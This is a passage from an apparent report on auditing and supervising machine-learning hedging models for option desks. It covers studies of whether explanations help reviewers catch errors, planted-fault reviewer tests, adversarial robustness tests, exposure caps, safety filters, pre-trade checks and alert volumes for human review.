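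Neural networks have handled somewhat larger problems, though still not hundreds of instruments. *A deep BSDE approach for the simultaneous pricing and delta-gamma hedging* (2025) covers a portfolio of 25 derivatives on 20 underlying assets. The networks estimate the portfolio's deltas and gammas, and the hedge offsets them. Offsetting both cut the variance of the final result to about a tenth of that under delta hedging alone. This approach helps with auditing because the networks, though opaque, produce quantities familiar to traders. Traders can compare an estimated delta with one from another pricing model, and the step from the deltas and gammas to the trade is ordinary arithmetic.

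A short formula or a band around the Black-Scholes hedge is the sensible starting point for a desk that hedges one kind of option with the index. A neural network should replace it only if it performs better on real prices after costs. A desk with hundreds of instruments will probably have to accept an opaque model somewhere, but it can still require the model to output net exposures and trading ranges for the whole book, which a risk manager can check, instead of hundreds of separate orders.

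## Do explanations help reviewers catch bad decisions?

Explanations often make people agree with a model more, but there is little evidence that they help people find its errors. The case for explanations and readable models depends on the assumption that a person who can see how a model chose a hedge is more likely to notice when the hedge is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly on everyday tasks such as pricing apartments and used cars.

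Studies of explanations measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Understanding is the ability to predict what the model will do. Trust is a person's stated confidence in the model or its explanation. Agreement is how often the person follows the model's advice. Detection is rejecting the model's wrong decisions while accepting its right ones. Of the four, only detection shows that an audit works. A reviewer could understand a hedging model, trust it and approve every hedge it proposed, including one based on a stale price.

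### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured all four outcomes. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw how the formula worked. The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

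The table shows the results of the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants.

| Outcome | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Error in guessing the formula's prediction | Smallest for people who saw the two-feature formula |
| Trust | Confidence in the prediction, from 1 to 5 | 0.25 higher with the two-feature formula visible than with the eight-feature formula hidden |
| Agreement | Distance between the person's estimate and the prediction | No significant difference between those two groups |
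| Detection | Correction of the inflated price | Smaller when the formula was visible |

A second experiment with lower prices and 750 people confirmed these results, except for the difference in confidence. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula were no worse than the others at correcting the model's mistakes. The fourth, with 800 people, tested a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the model's mistakes less than those who didn't. Both groups corrected more when they were warned, and the difference between them was no longer significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the details of the formula had probably distracted people from the odd apartments.

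A hedging desk could show similar warnings. ProtoHedge could flag a market that is far from all its prototypes, and X Hedging could flag a decision that rests on only a few training cases. But the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. A desk would need a program to find unusual hedges, and it would miss some.

There is less evidence that people can follow a large set of decision trees. Aaslund and colleagues say that the visible steps in X Hedging increase trust, but they did not test this on users. They rely on *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) for the claim that people understand sets of trees. Herm and colleagues asked medical students to rate how well different models explained their predictions on a seven-point scale. For predicting heart disease, 100 students gave a single tree a median rating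 of 6 and a random forest of 100 trees a 5. For detecting brain tumours, another 101 students gave both a 4. Neural networks scored 2 in both tests.

These ratings measure how good an explanation seemed, and nobody checked whether the students could predict a model's output or find its mistakes. The ratings may not apply to X Hedging, because each tree in a random forest, unlike a boosted tree, makes a complete prediction.

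Herm and colleagues also asked 98 students to rate explanations for the neural network. Highlighting the parts of a scan that influenced the result and showing similar scans each scored 6, while counterfactuals, which show hypothetical changes to the scan, scored 4. A hedging desk that chose explanations by popularity might therefore reject counterfactuals, although they are easy to check.

### More agreement, but little better detection

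A recent experiment clearly separates agreeing with an AI system from detecting its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were overpriced. All had bought or evaluated used cars before, but none were professional dealers. Each judged 16 cars with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Half also saw written explanations. Independently of that, half saw not only the system's overall verdict but also its separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical details.

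| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, but only because people agreed more often with a system that was usually right. People who saw explanations rejected wrong advice slightly less often, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Given the margin of error, explanations may have increased the rejection rate, but only to about 44%. Even the group that saw both explanations and separate verdicts was right only 66.9% of the time, less often than if its members had always followed the AI.

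People were significantly less likely to reject wrong advice when the system gave separate verdicts. The effect came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed, where the rejection rate fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. People treated agreement as confirmation, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the system was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed.

A formula distilled from a hedging network isn't independent of the network, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a hedge is right than agreement between independent sources usually is. If both receive the same stale index price, they will probably produce nearly the same wrong hedge, and a reviewer who sees the two numbers side by side may feel reassured.

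Other studies find that explanations can increase the acceptance of bad advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied on the AI more when they saw explanations written by language models, largely in cases where the AI was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. A pilot study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), found that people accepted 62.0% of wrong recommendations without an explanation, 62.5% with one based on input features, and 70.9% with one that showed predicted outcomes. A pilot can only suggest such a difference, but a desk should be careful about showing reviewers a hedge's simulated profit and loss, because a faulty simulator can still produce an attractive forecast.

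The wider literature offers only modest support for explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments. It reported effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

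An update on generative AI partly changes that finding. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers. The overall pattern was similar. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. That result is exploratory, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. It also doesn't show that reviewers caught more errors, because people can make the same gain by agreeing more often with a good model.

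### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject one when it is right. In the used-car experiment, participants without explanations made both errors, accepting 60% of the wrong advice and rejecting 30% of the right advice. Making reviewers more suspicious of all advice would lead them to accept less wrong advice but reject more right advice.

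Automation bias may arise partly because the model's answer influences a person's own judgement. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the price of a real apartment with an unusual layout. People who saw the model's inflated price made worse estimates than people who had no model. The researchers suggested asking people for their own estimate first. A risk manager could write down a hedge, or at least a range, before she sees the model's 0.470.

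The change from her first answer to her final one would also show how much the model had influenced her. Researchers call this the weight of advice:

weight = |final answer − first answer| / |model's answer − first answer|

If a reviewer starts at 0.516 and settles on 0.493 after seeing the model's 0.470, the weight is 0.5 because she moved halfway to the model's figure. The weight measures agreement with the model, so a high weight is good when the model is right and bad when the price is stale.

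However, hiding the model's answer can make people less accurate when the model is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on 122 difficult questions. Help that showed people the model's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, on those it got wrong. The other kind gave people parts of the question to solve without the model's answers. It carried less risk of overreliance, but on questions the model got right, people's accuracy was 25.1 points lower than with the first kind.

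Algorithm aversion may come more from overconfidence than from a simple dislike of machines. In the third apartment experiment, about 200 people saw predictions labelled as a model's, and about 200 saw the same predictions labelled as a human expert's. Both groups followed the predictions equally closely. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a 249-person study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which people who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted.

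Earlier research found that people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. This can lead reviewers to lose confidence in a sound hedging model, because a good hedge loses money whenever the position it protects makes money. Those losses will look like mistakes to a reviewer who sees only the hedge's results, so she needs to see the combined profit or loss of the hedge and the position.

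*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into those that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that tell them more about the system. Attributions belong to the second group, while a second index price gives the reviewer evidence about the hedge itself. Explanations may help more when they show how the model's reasoning differs from the person's own, as *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also reports. That is a reason to explain the hedge gap instead of the whole hedge, although nobody seems to have tested this with hedges.

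### Do human overrides improve results?

Outside finance, the average override in these experiments reduced accuracy. Participants in the used-car study overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In the apartment study, people would have been more accurate on typical apartments if they had accepted the model's price, but their adjustments improved on its price for the unusual real apartment. Overrides may therefore be worth allowing for rare, large errors, even if most of them do harm.

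Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis suggests that pairing a person with an AI helps when the person is the better of the two alone. In those cases, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one study they cite, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

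A risk manager is unlikely to calculate a better hedge than a well-tested model, but she may know that a data feed has failed or that another desk has just sold the same risk. Her review should focus on information she has that the model lacks.

There is much less direct evidence about overrides of financial models. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) studies how loan managers in commercial lending adjust the credit ratings produced by a scorecard, and tries to reproduce their adjustments with machine learning. Success would show that the managers adjust ratings consistently. Testing whether their adjustments help would require comparing the original and adjusted ratings with the losses on the loans.

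A hedging desk can measure the value of an override more easily than a lender can, because a lender never learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. A desk too small to move the market can calculate what the rejected hedge would have earned on the same price path. Suppose the risk manager in the running example replaces the model's 0.470 with 0.516. Her override saves 0.27 if the index ends at 94 and costs 0.28 if it ends at 106. One case is almost no evidence of how good her judgement is, so the desk needs many overrides from different market periods, and should compare the worst outcomes as well as the averages.

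### From used cars to hedges

Controlled experiments with traders, portfolio managers, risk managers or model validators are hard to find. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) examines how finance professionals rank explainability against other priorities. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021) studied whether explanations affect people's willingness to use an automated financial adviser. Neither study focuses on whether explanations help people catch errors.

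Professionals may do better than the participants in these experiments. In the used-car study, people who knew more about cars rejected more of the wrong advice. *AutoAnalysis* found that people recruited from online work platforms tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did. A risk manager can also compare the AI's hedge with the Black-Scholes hedge, a kind of benchmark that someone judging a used car doesn't have.

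Other differences make hedging decisions harder to review. Mishra and colleagues' system was wrong in a quarter of cases. A hedging model in live use should be wrong far less often, and reviewers may stop looking carefully when they rarely find errors. Judging a hedge is less clear-cut than judging whether a car is overpriced, because several hedge ratios can be reasonable for the same call. Market noise also makes it hard for reviewers to learn from results.

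Credit decisions are also a poor guide, because a loan officer may have met the borrower and learned something the scorecard lacks. A risk manager seldom has such private information about a share index.

The percentages from these studies therefore shouldn't be used to predict how many bad hedges a risk manager would catch. But their main warning probably applies to her, because she can't learn that an input was false from an explanation that describes only how the model used its inputs.

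### A test with planted faults

A bank could test whether explanations help its own reviewers by planting known faults in a sample of proposed hedges and asking the reviewers to find them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used a similar method for AI-assisted writing. It put errors into three of five writing projects and scored missed errors separately from needless corrections. People's feedback was generally less accurate on the projects with errors.

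For hedging, the sample should contain sound and faulty hedges that look alike. The running example provides four.

| Reason the model sells 0.470 units | Status in the test | Evidence that could identify it |
|---|---|---|
| It is saving on trading costs | Sound | The hedge changes with the existing position |
| It expects volatility to rise when the index falls | Sound, if recent data support it | Recent changes in the index and implied volatility |
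| It is betting on a rising market | Faulty | The policy takes a position even with nothing to hedge |
| It received a stale index price | Faulty | A second price source |

All four have the same hedge gap, so a reviewer can't score well by rejecting every large gap. The bank should create the faults by changing the inputs or retraining the model, then run the normal explanation software on the result. Researchers who wrote the explanations by hand might give away the answer.

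The reviewers should be people who do this work, and each should see several displays with different hedges in each. One display would show only the proposed hedge and the Black-Scholes hedge. Others would add attributions, a counterfactual, or a second price with a warning about unusual inputs. Another would add a paragraph about as long as a real explanation but with no useful information. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which empty explanations increased trust, so the bank needs to know whether real explanations help reviewers more than empty ones do.

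If a display raised the share of faults caught from 40% to 60%, the bank would need about 95 reviews of faulty hedges per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Ten reviewers could provide these by each judging ten faulty hedges per display, but in practice the bank would need more reviewers because one person's answers tend to resemble one another. With five displays and three sound hedges for every faulty one, each reviewer would judge 200 hedges, which would take over three hours at a minute each.

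The bank should record how many faults reviewers catch, how many sound hedges they reject and how long they take. It should also ask reviewers to name the fault, so that a lucky rejection doesn't count as catching one. These invented results show why the bank needs all the measures.

| Display | Faults caught | Sound hedges rejected | Time per hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge and benchmark only | 40% | 20% | 40 seconds |
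| With attributions | 60% | 40% | 60 seconds |
| With a second price and a warning | 60% | 20% | 60 seconds |

In this test, reviewers who see attributions reject 20 percentage points more of both the faulty hedges and the sound ones, so attributions make them more suspicious without helping them tell the two apart. The second price and the warning improve detection. Some of that improvement could come from the extra 20 seconds of review time, so the bank should repeat the test with equal time for every display.

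Even the best display in the table might be impractical in live trading. If one hedge in 100 is faulty, reviewers checking 1,000 hedges would catch 6 of the 10 faulty ones and reject 198 sound ones. Reviewers may also be more alert than usual when they know they are being tested. The bank could check this by planting a few faulty hedges among the normal proposals and blocking those orders from reaching the market. If reviewers then catch no more faults with attributions than with the empty paragraph, the desk should stop asking them to read attributions before approving a hedge.

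## What can be tested and limited before a hedge is executed?

Reviewers who read explanations still miss many errors, so a firm needs other ways to stop a bad hedge. Before approving a policy, a validator can run it in markets where she knows what a good hedge looks like, and in markets that differ from the training data. Once the policy is in use, a program can reduce, replace or block its trades.

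### Tests with a known answer

In a simulated market with constant volatility, no trading costs and no upward drift, the Black-Scholes hedge is close to the best possible. A policy trained there should sell about 0.516 units in the running example. If it sells 0.470, the reason can't be costs, changing volatility or a bet on a rising market, so the validator should look for a fault in the training program. The neural network in the *ProtoHedge* study, which did worse than Black-Scholes in a similar market, would probably have failed this test.

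Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026) ran a harder version in *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy trades the index and a second, longer-dated option, which offsets the effect of changes in volatility. They trained it in a Heston simulator, where theory gives the correct amounts of both. Without trading costs, the policy reproduced the theoretical hedge, although its inputs were only prices, its own holdings and the contract terms, not the simulator's volatility. No instrument in the simulator earned more than cash on average, so the policy could not lower its measured risk by betting on a rising market.

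They then tested the approach on S&P 500 options from 2019 to 2022. The policy's profits and losses varied less than those of the hedge traders usually calculate for the same two instruments, and trading costs were similar. But the policy consistently held more of the second option than the traders' hedge did, as the Heston model's own hedge does. Its advantage also came mostly from periods of high volatility. A policy that passes a recovery test has learned the simulator's solution, so it also reproduces any errors in the simulator.

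The firm will also retrain the policy with realistic costs and volatility before using it, and then there is no exact answer to compare it with. The validator can still check the final version against rules that hold in almost any market. Suppose the index is at 100 and a call with a strike of 110 expires tomorrow. At 20% volatility, a 10-point rise in a day is about eight standard deviations, so the call needs almost no hedge. If the strike is 90 instead, the bank should sell almost one full unit of the index. If costs are proportional to the value traded and the risk measure is CVaR, doubling both the index price and the strike should leave the hedge ratio unchanged.

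These tests need no market data, and a program can run thousands of them in minutes. The validator should look at the raw output as well as the final hedge. For the call with a strike of 110, Zernikov's 2016 formula gives −0.093 before he limits it to the range from 0 to 1. Without that limit, the bank would buy the index and add to the exposure it is trying to hedge.

### Small changes that cause large losses

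A policy can pass all these tests and still depend on fine details of its training paths. He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, searched for such weaknesses. They trained a policy on Heston paths to minimise CVaR, then altered the test paths to make its losses as large as possible:

maximise the average loss on the altered paths, subject to (average of dₙᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ δ

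Here dₙ is the largest gap between path n and its altered version on any date, and δ is the size of the attack. A larger p forces the program to spread the changes more evenly across paths. The program calculates how the loss responds to each price, moves the prices in the direction that increases the loss, and repeats this 20 times, scaling the changes back if they exceed the limit.

The table compares the ordinary policy with one that He and colleagues trained on both normal and altered paths, a method called adversarial training. The figures come from separate tests, so small differences between the columns mean little.

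| Size of attack (δ) | Loss, ordinary policy | Loss, policy trained against attacks of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.928 | 1.980 |
| 0.05 | 2.136 | 2.106 |
| 0.1 | 2.447 | 2.255 |
| 0.3 | 4.577 | 3.116 |
| 0.5 | 8.075 | 4.316 |

An attack of 0.1 raised the ordinary policy's loss by 27%, and an attack of 0.5 more than quadrupled it. If the simulated prices start at 100, which would fit the paper's covariance figures, 0.1 is 0.1% of the starting price. Attacks smaller than that hardly changed the paths' covariances and changed their autocorrelations by less than 0.005. A validator who checks only whether simulated prices have the same statistics as real ones could therefore miss a difference that greatly affects the hedge.

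These losses are a worst case for one particular policy, because real prices aren't chosen to hurt a bank's network. They are most useful for comparing policies. The paper doesn't report how a conventional hedge performs under the same attacks, so a validator should add that comparison.

The attacks also change the market, so they affect both the network's inputs and the profit on the hedge, whereas a faulty data feed changes only the inputs. To test how the model responds to a faulty feed, the validator can alter one input slightly and compare how much the model's hedge and the Black-Scholes hedge change. In the running example, an error of 0.1 in the index price changes the Black-Scholes hedge by about 0.005 units. A model whose hedge changed by 0.05 would be ten times as sensitive, and routine errors in the feed could make it trade unnecessarily.

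### When the market differs from the training data

*Rethinking Synthetic Scenario Realism* (2026) separates two reasons a trained hedge can fall short of the best possible one. The simulator may differ from the real market, and the program has trained on only a limited number of simulated paths.

The second problem can be severe. When He and colleagues trained policies on only 5,000 Heston paths each, the average loss was 6.21 and the worst policy's was 10.62. Adversarial training reduced them to 2.86 and 3.60. With 100,000 paths, the two methods were almost equal, at 1.950 and 1.947. A firm that uses a simulator can therefore get most of the benefit by generating more paths instead of using adversarial training, which takes about ten times as much computing. Adversarial training is more attractive for a firm that trains on real prices, because 5,000 separate months of history would take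 more than 400 years to collect.

More paths from the same simulator don't help if the simulator is wrong. He and colleagues tested this with five large US companies, using training paths based on share prices from the 250 days before 8 March 2020. The tests began on 9 March, as markets were crashing. The policies hedged an option that pays out if a share's average price ends up below its starting price, rescaled to 10. Before counting any premium, the ordinary policy lost 4.34 on Microsoft and the adversarially trained one lost 0.56.

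They also tried drawing the simulator's settings from the whole range seen since 2008. With ordinary training, this beat the fixed settings for all five companies on the single crash path, but did worse for four of the five over 300 overlapping periods up to September 2021. A validator who had tested only the crash would have drawn the wrong conclusion about this approach. Adversarial training with fixed settings was best for all five in the longer test, though the 300 periods include only about 13 that don't overlap with one another.

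A policy can also do well in tests on later data because it took a bet that happened to make money. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (2026) describes a policy trained on real S&P 500 options and tested on data from 2018 to 2023. It did better than delta hedging in both the 2020 crash and the 2022 selloff, but the researchers had picked the period in each episode when delta hedging did worst, which favours any alternative. When clients' trades left the dealer exposed to losses if the index rose, the policy hedged too little, especially after prices had fallen. This left the dealer with a position that gains when the market falls further, and that position made money in both episodes. The researchers acknowledge that a rising market may reverse some of the gains, so a validator should test the policy in recoveries as well as crashes.

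The choice of training years involves a compromise. Older data may describe a market that no longer exists, but using only recent data leaves the program with little to learn from. Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, measure the amount of usable data as

effective sample size = 1 / Σ wₙ²

where wₙ is the weight on observation n and the weights sum to one. If a firm gives ten years of data equal weight, the effective sample is ten years and the average age is 5.5 years. If it halves the weight with each year of age, the average age falls to about two years, but the effective sample falls to three. They choose the weights according to how fast the market is changing, then train against altered paths and against a shift in weight towards the paths on which the policy does badly. In their simulations, this combination helped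 most when the market's behaviour changed over time.

Before testing a model on a crisis period, the validator needs to decide what counts as a good result. *Autonomous AI Agents for Option Hedging* (2026) compares several hedging models in the first quarter of 2020 and the calmer second quarter of 2025. Results varied much more in the crisis, and the ranking of the models often depended on whether they were judged by their typical or worst outcomes. If nobody has chosen the measure beforehand, the model's builder can pick the one that makes the model look best.

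Historical data contain few crises, so the validator also has to simulate some. In *Tail-Safe Hedging*, Zhang (2025) varies the level and shape of implied volatilities, the correlation between the index and volatility, the effect of trades on prices, and the time left to expiry. Trading costs should also rise in these scenarios because, as Lucius and colleagues note, the gap between buying and selling prices widens under stress. A slow change can do as much damage as a crash, so the validator could also simulate a year like 2022, when Zernikov's network failed because volatility hardly rose as the index fell.

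### Capping the model's output

However well a policy does in these tests, a firm can also limit what it is allowed to hold. In the swaption study, Ahmadi and Godin put two caps on the hedge:

exposure to each swap ≤ L₁ × (|V| + B)

total exposure ≤ L₂ × (|V| + B)

Exposure is the size of the position multiplied by the swap's current value, ignoring signs. V is the value of the hedging portfolio, B is a fixed buffer, and L₁ and L₂ are multipliers that reflect the desk's appetite for risk. Ahmadi and Godin used B = 1, L₁ = 2 and L₂ = 3. If the portfolio is worth 0.05, the caps are 2 × (0.05 + 1) = 2.10 for each swap and 3 × (0.05 + 1) = 3.15 in total.

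Suppose the network's proposed exposures are 2.5 and 1.5, which exceed both caps. The program replaces them with the permitted pair that has the smallest sum of squared changes, an operation called projection. The total is over its cap by 4.00 − 3.15 = 0.85, so the program subtracts half of that, 0.425, from each exposure, which gives 2.075 and 1.075. The first exposure is now below its own cap of 2.10, so no further change is needed.

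An explanation of the network's output no longer fully explains the trade. While the total cap binds, the first exposure after projection is

x₁ = (e₁ − e₂ + 3.15) / 2

where e₁ and e₂ are the network's proposals. If a change in interest rates raises the second proposal from 1.5 to 1.6 and leaves the first alone, the executed exposure to the first swap falls from 2.075 to 2.025. Attributions for the network's first output would give that change in rates no credit. The reviewer should calculate them for the network and the projection together, and look at the proposed and executed positions side by side.

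Ahmadi and Godin applied the caps after training because including them made training less stable. The policy therefore never learned to hedge within the caps, and the closest permitted hedge is not necessarily the least risky.

The caps have two weaknesses. A swap agreed at the current market rate is initially worth nothing, so a bank could hold an enormous position in it without using up any of the limit. A cap on the loss from a small change in interest rates would prevent this. The caps also rise with the absolute value of the portfolio, so a large loss lets the model trade more. If the portfolio's value falls from 0.05 to −0.50, the cap for each swap rises from 2.10 to 3.00. Ahmadi and Godin mention the simple remedy of using the portfolio's starting value throughout.

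### Filters that change a trade as little as possible

A safety filter is a more general version of the same idea. It takes the trade that a model proposes and finds the closest one that satisfies a list of constraints. Zhang's filter can limit borrowing, short positions, order sizes, the speed of trading and the distance from a target exposure. It can also require the bank to slow down as it approaches a limit:

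room left after the trade ≥ (1 − a) × room left now

Suppose a desk has a net exposure limit of 100 units and a current exposure of 80, which leaves 20 units of room. With a = 0.25, the next trade must leave at least 15 of those units. If the model proposes adding 12 units, the filter reduces the trade to 5.

Zhang proves that a desk that starts within its limits will stay within them if the filter can satisfy every constraint and someone knows the largest possible error in the filter's forecast of the next exposure. The filter must also keep an extra margin at least as large as the effect of that error. If market movements can add as much as 3 units to the exposure before the next trade, the desk must keep 18 units of room instead of 15, and the filter allows a trade of only 2. The guarantee can still fail in a sudden market move, when a risk manager would most want it. If the index jumps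 and the exposure rises by 25 units, for example, it reaches 107 and breaks the limit.

The constraints can also conflict. In a crash, the desk may have to sell 30 units at once to get back within its exposure limit, while a limit on trading speed allows only 10. Zhang's filter then permits a breach, penalises it heavily in the calculation and records it. Zhang reports no breaches of hard constraints when the filter could satisfy them all, which is true almost by definition. A firm needs to know how often the filter fails to find a trade that satisfies them all, and Zhang says only that this was rare in simulations.

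All the tests used simulated markets. Zhang reports smaller losses in roughly the worst 1% to 3% of cases, with little change in typical results. A related paper, *Tail-Safe Stochastic-Control SPX-VIX Hedging* (2025), states that its guarantees don't cover performance in real markets without calibration.

Filters are still easier to audit than the networks they restrict, because the program can report which limit reduced a trade and by how much. In Zhang's design, however, the calculation includes a term for trading costs, so the filter can alter a trade even when no limit applies. A reviewer who sees only the list of active limits would find no reason for that change.

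### Checking a single order

Before an order leaves, a program can check it in several ways, in addition to any controls that the law requires.

| Check | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Price | The model's index price with a second source |
| Hedge gap | The model's hedge with the Black-Scholes hedge |
| Familiarity | Today's inputs with the training data |
| Size | The order, and the resulting position, with fixed limits |
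| Cost | The current cost of trading with the cost assumed in training |
| Liquidity | The order with the quantity available in the market |

Suppose the firm sets tolerances of 0.03 and 0.06 for the hedge gap. The program accepts a gap of up to 0.03 in either direction, sends the order to a trader for review if the gap is between 0.03 and 0.06, and uses the Black-Scholes hedge if the gap is larger. The gap in the running example is −0.046, so the order goes to the trader.

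If the price check has passed, the program can sell 0.470 units at once, because both the model and the benchmark would sell at least that much. The trader can then decide about the remaining 0.046. Blocking the whole order while she decides would be a mistake, because the bank would own a call with no hedge.

The benchmark must use the second price source. If the index is at 100 but both calculations use the stale price of 99.07, the Black-Scholes hedge is also 0.470, the gap is zero and the faulty order passes.

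Sensible tolerances are hard to choose. The average gap in Zernikov's tests was larger than 0.03 in five of the nine years, so the lower tolerance would send many ordinary orders for review. The upper tolerance would not have stopped a typical order in 2022, when the average gap was 0.045. A fixed tolerance is also too loose for calls that need only a small hedge. If a call's delta is 0.02 and the model sells nothing, the gap is within 0.03, but a thousand such calls leave 20 units unhedged. The firm should therefore also set a separate tolerance for the whole book.

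To check familiarity, a program can measure how far today's inputs are from their average in the training data, allowing for the way they move together. For two inputs that are a and b standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of ρ, a common measure (the Mahalanobis distance) is

distance² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the inputs are the daily changes in the index and in implied volatility, with a correlation of −0.8. If the index falls by two standard deviations and volatility rises by two, the distance is 2.1. If both fall by two, it is 6.3, because the training data contain few such days. Checking each input separately would miss the difference. If both fall by half a standard deviation, the distance is 1.6, which looks ordinary, so the check can catch a very unusual day but not a long run of slightly unusual ones like those of 2022.

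Cost and liquidity matter more as orders grow. In Zhang's simulator, the cost per unit is half the gap between the buying and selling prices, plus an amount proportional to the size of the order, plus the lingering effect of earlier trades. Suppose a bank hedges a thousand calls by selling 470 units, the price gap is 0.02 and each unit sold lowers the price by 0.0001. Ignoring earlier trades, the cost is 0.01 + 0.047 = 0.057 per unit, or about 27 in total, compared with less than 5 in a check based only on the quoted prices.

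### Running the model beside the existing hedge

Before a model trades, a firm can run it on live data without executing its orders. The firm keeps its existing hedge while a program records what the model would have done. This can reveal late prices, missing inputs, slow calculations and hedge gaps that never appeared in the simulator.

During the trial, the model's daily input needs to include the position its own earlier proposals would have produced. If the program supplies the bank's actual Black-Scholes position instead, each proposal starts from a hedge the model would not have held, and the trial tests a different sequence of trades from the one the model would produce in live use.

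A short trial is weak evidence of whether the model hedges better. With a constant gap of −0.046 and typical index moves of about 1.3 points a day, the two hedges' results differ by about 0.06 per call each day, in a direction that depends on the market. Over 60 trading days, chance alone typically produces a difference of around 0.45 either way. A short trial can also miss rare faults. A data error that occurs on one day in 100 has a 55% chance of not appearing in 60 days. And since the model places no orders, the trial can't show how its trades would move prices.

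The firm can learn about that by introducing the model gradually. One way is to execute only part of the gap:

hedge = benchmark + share × gap

With a share of 25%, the bank in the running example sells 0.516 − 0.0115 = 0.5045 units. The firm can raise the share to 50% and then 100% if costs and hedging errors stay within limits it set beforehand. It also needs rules for scaling back. In Zhang's plan, repeated breaches lead first to smaller trades and then to a freeze on their size. If the filter's calculation fails, the desk returns to a simpler baseline.

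Switching back to Black-Scholes costs money, and a freeze can leave the bank with too little protection in a falling market. If the model has a gap of −0.046 on a thousand bought calls, the bank has to sell another 46 units to switch back, perhaps when few people want to buy. The bank should include that trade in its crisis tests before it lets the model control the full hedge.

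## How much can a person review while the model is trading?

Suppose a bank's model re-hedges 400 option positions every five minutes during a trading day of six and a half hours. That makes 78 rounds and 31,200 decisions. Reviewing each decision for one minute would take 520 hours, so the bank would need 80 reviewers working all day without a break.

The bank could instead use a program to flag suspicious decisions and have a person check only those. Suppose 0.1% of decisions are bad, and the program flags 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the sound ones. On an average day it misses three of the 31 bad decisions and flags the other 28, along with 312 sound ones. Only about 8% of the 340 flagged decisions are bad, and reviewing all 340 at a minute each takes one person 5.7 hours.

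The reviewer will also make mistakes. In the invented test with planted faults, reviewers with the best display caught 60% of the faulty hedges and rejected 20% of the sound ones. At those rates, she would stop 17 faulty hedges and 62 sound ones a day.

The best way to make the alerts more useful is to reduce false alarms. If the program caught every bad decision but still flagged 1% of the sound ones, only 9% of alerts would be real, up from 8%. If it still missed a tenth of the bad decisions but flagged only 0.1% of the sound ones, 47% of alerts would be real. The bank could, for example, raise an alert only when a large hedge gap has lasted for two rounds, though it would then learn of a sudden fault five minutes later.

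Real faults also tend to affect many decisions at once. A stale index price spoils all 400 decisions in a round, and a program that checks each decision separately will send 400 alerts about one broken feed. The program should group alerts that share an input. On most other days there may be no bad decisions, so the reviewer sees hundreds of false alarms and gets used to dismissing them, a habit that automation bias makes worse.

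In a volatile market, more of the model's sound decisions look unusual and trigger alerts. If the false-alarm rate rises to 3%, about 12 alerts arrive in each five-minute round, and one reviewer has time for five. The other seven can't wait long, because the model soon makes new proposals for the same positions. The program applies its default to them, which might be to send the order, block it or use the benchmark hedge. On a busy day, the default applies to more flagged hedges than the reviewer can check, so a validator should test the default as carefully as the model.

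### Approving, checking exceptions and supervising

A person can supervise a hedging model in three main ways, which suit different trading frequencies.

| Form of supervision | Hedging frequency it suits | What the reviewer can know in time |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every trade | Weekly or monthly, or a few large trades a day | Where the inputs came from, why the model differs from the benchmark, what other desks hold |
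| Review of exceptions | From daily to every few minutes | Which check failed, and what a second price source shows |
| Supervision with power to stop | Any, including many times a second | The exposure of the whole book and how it is changing |

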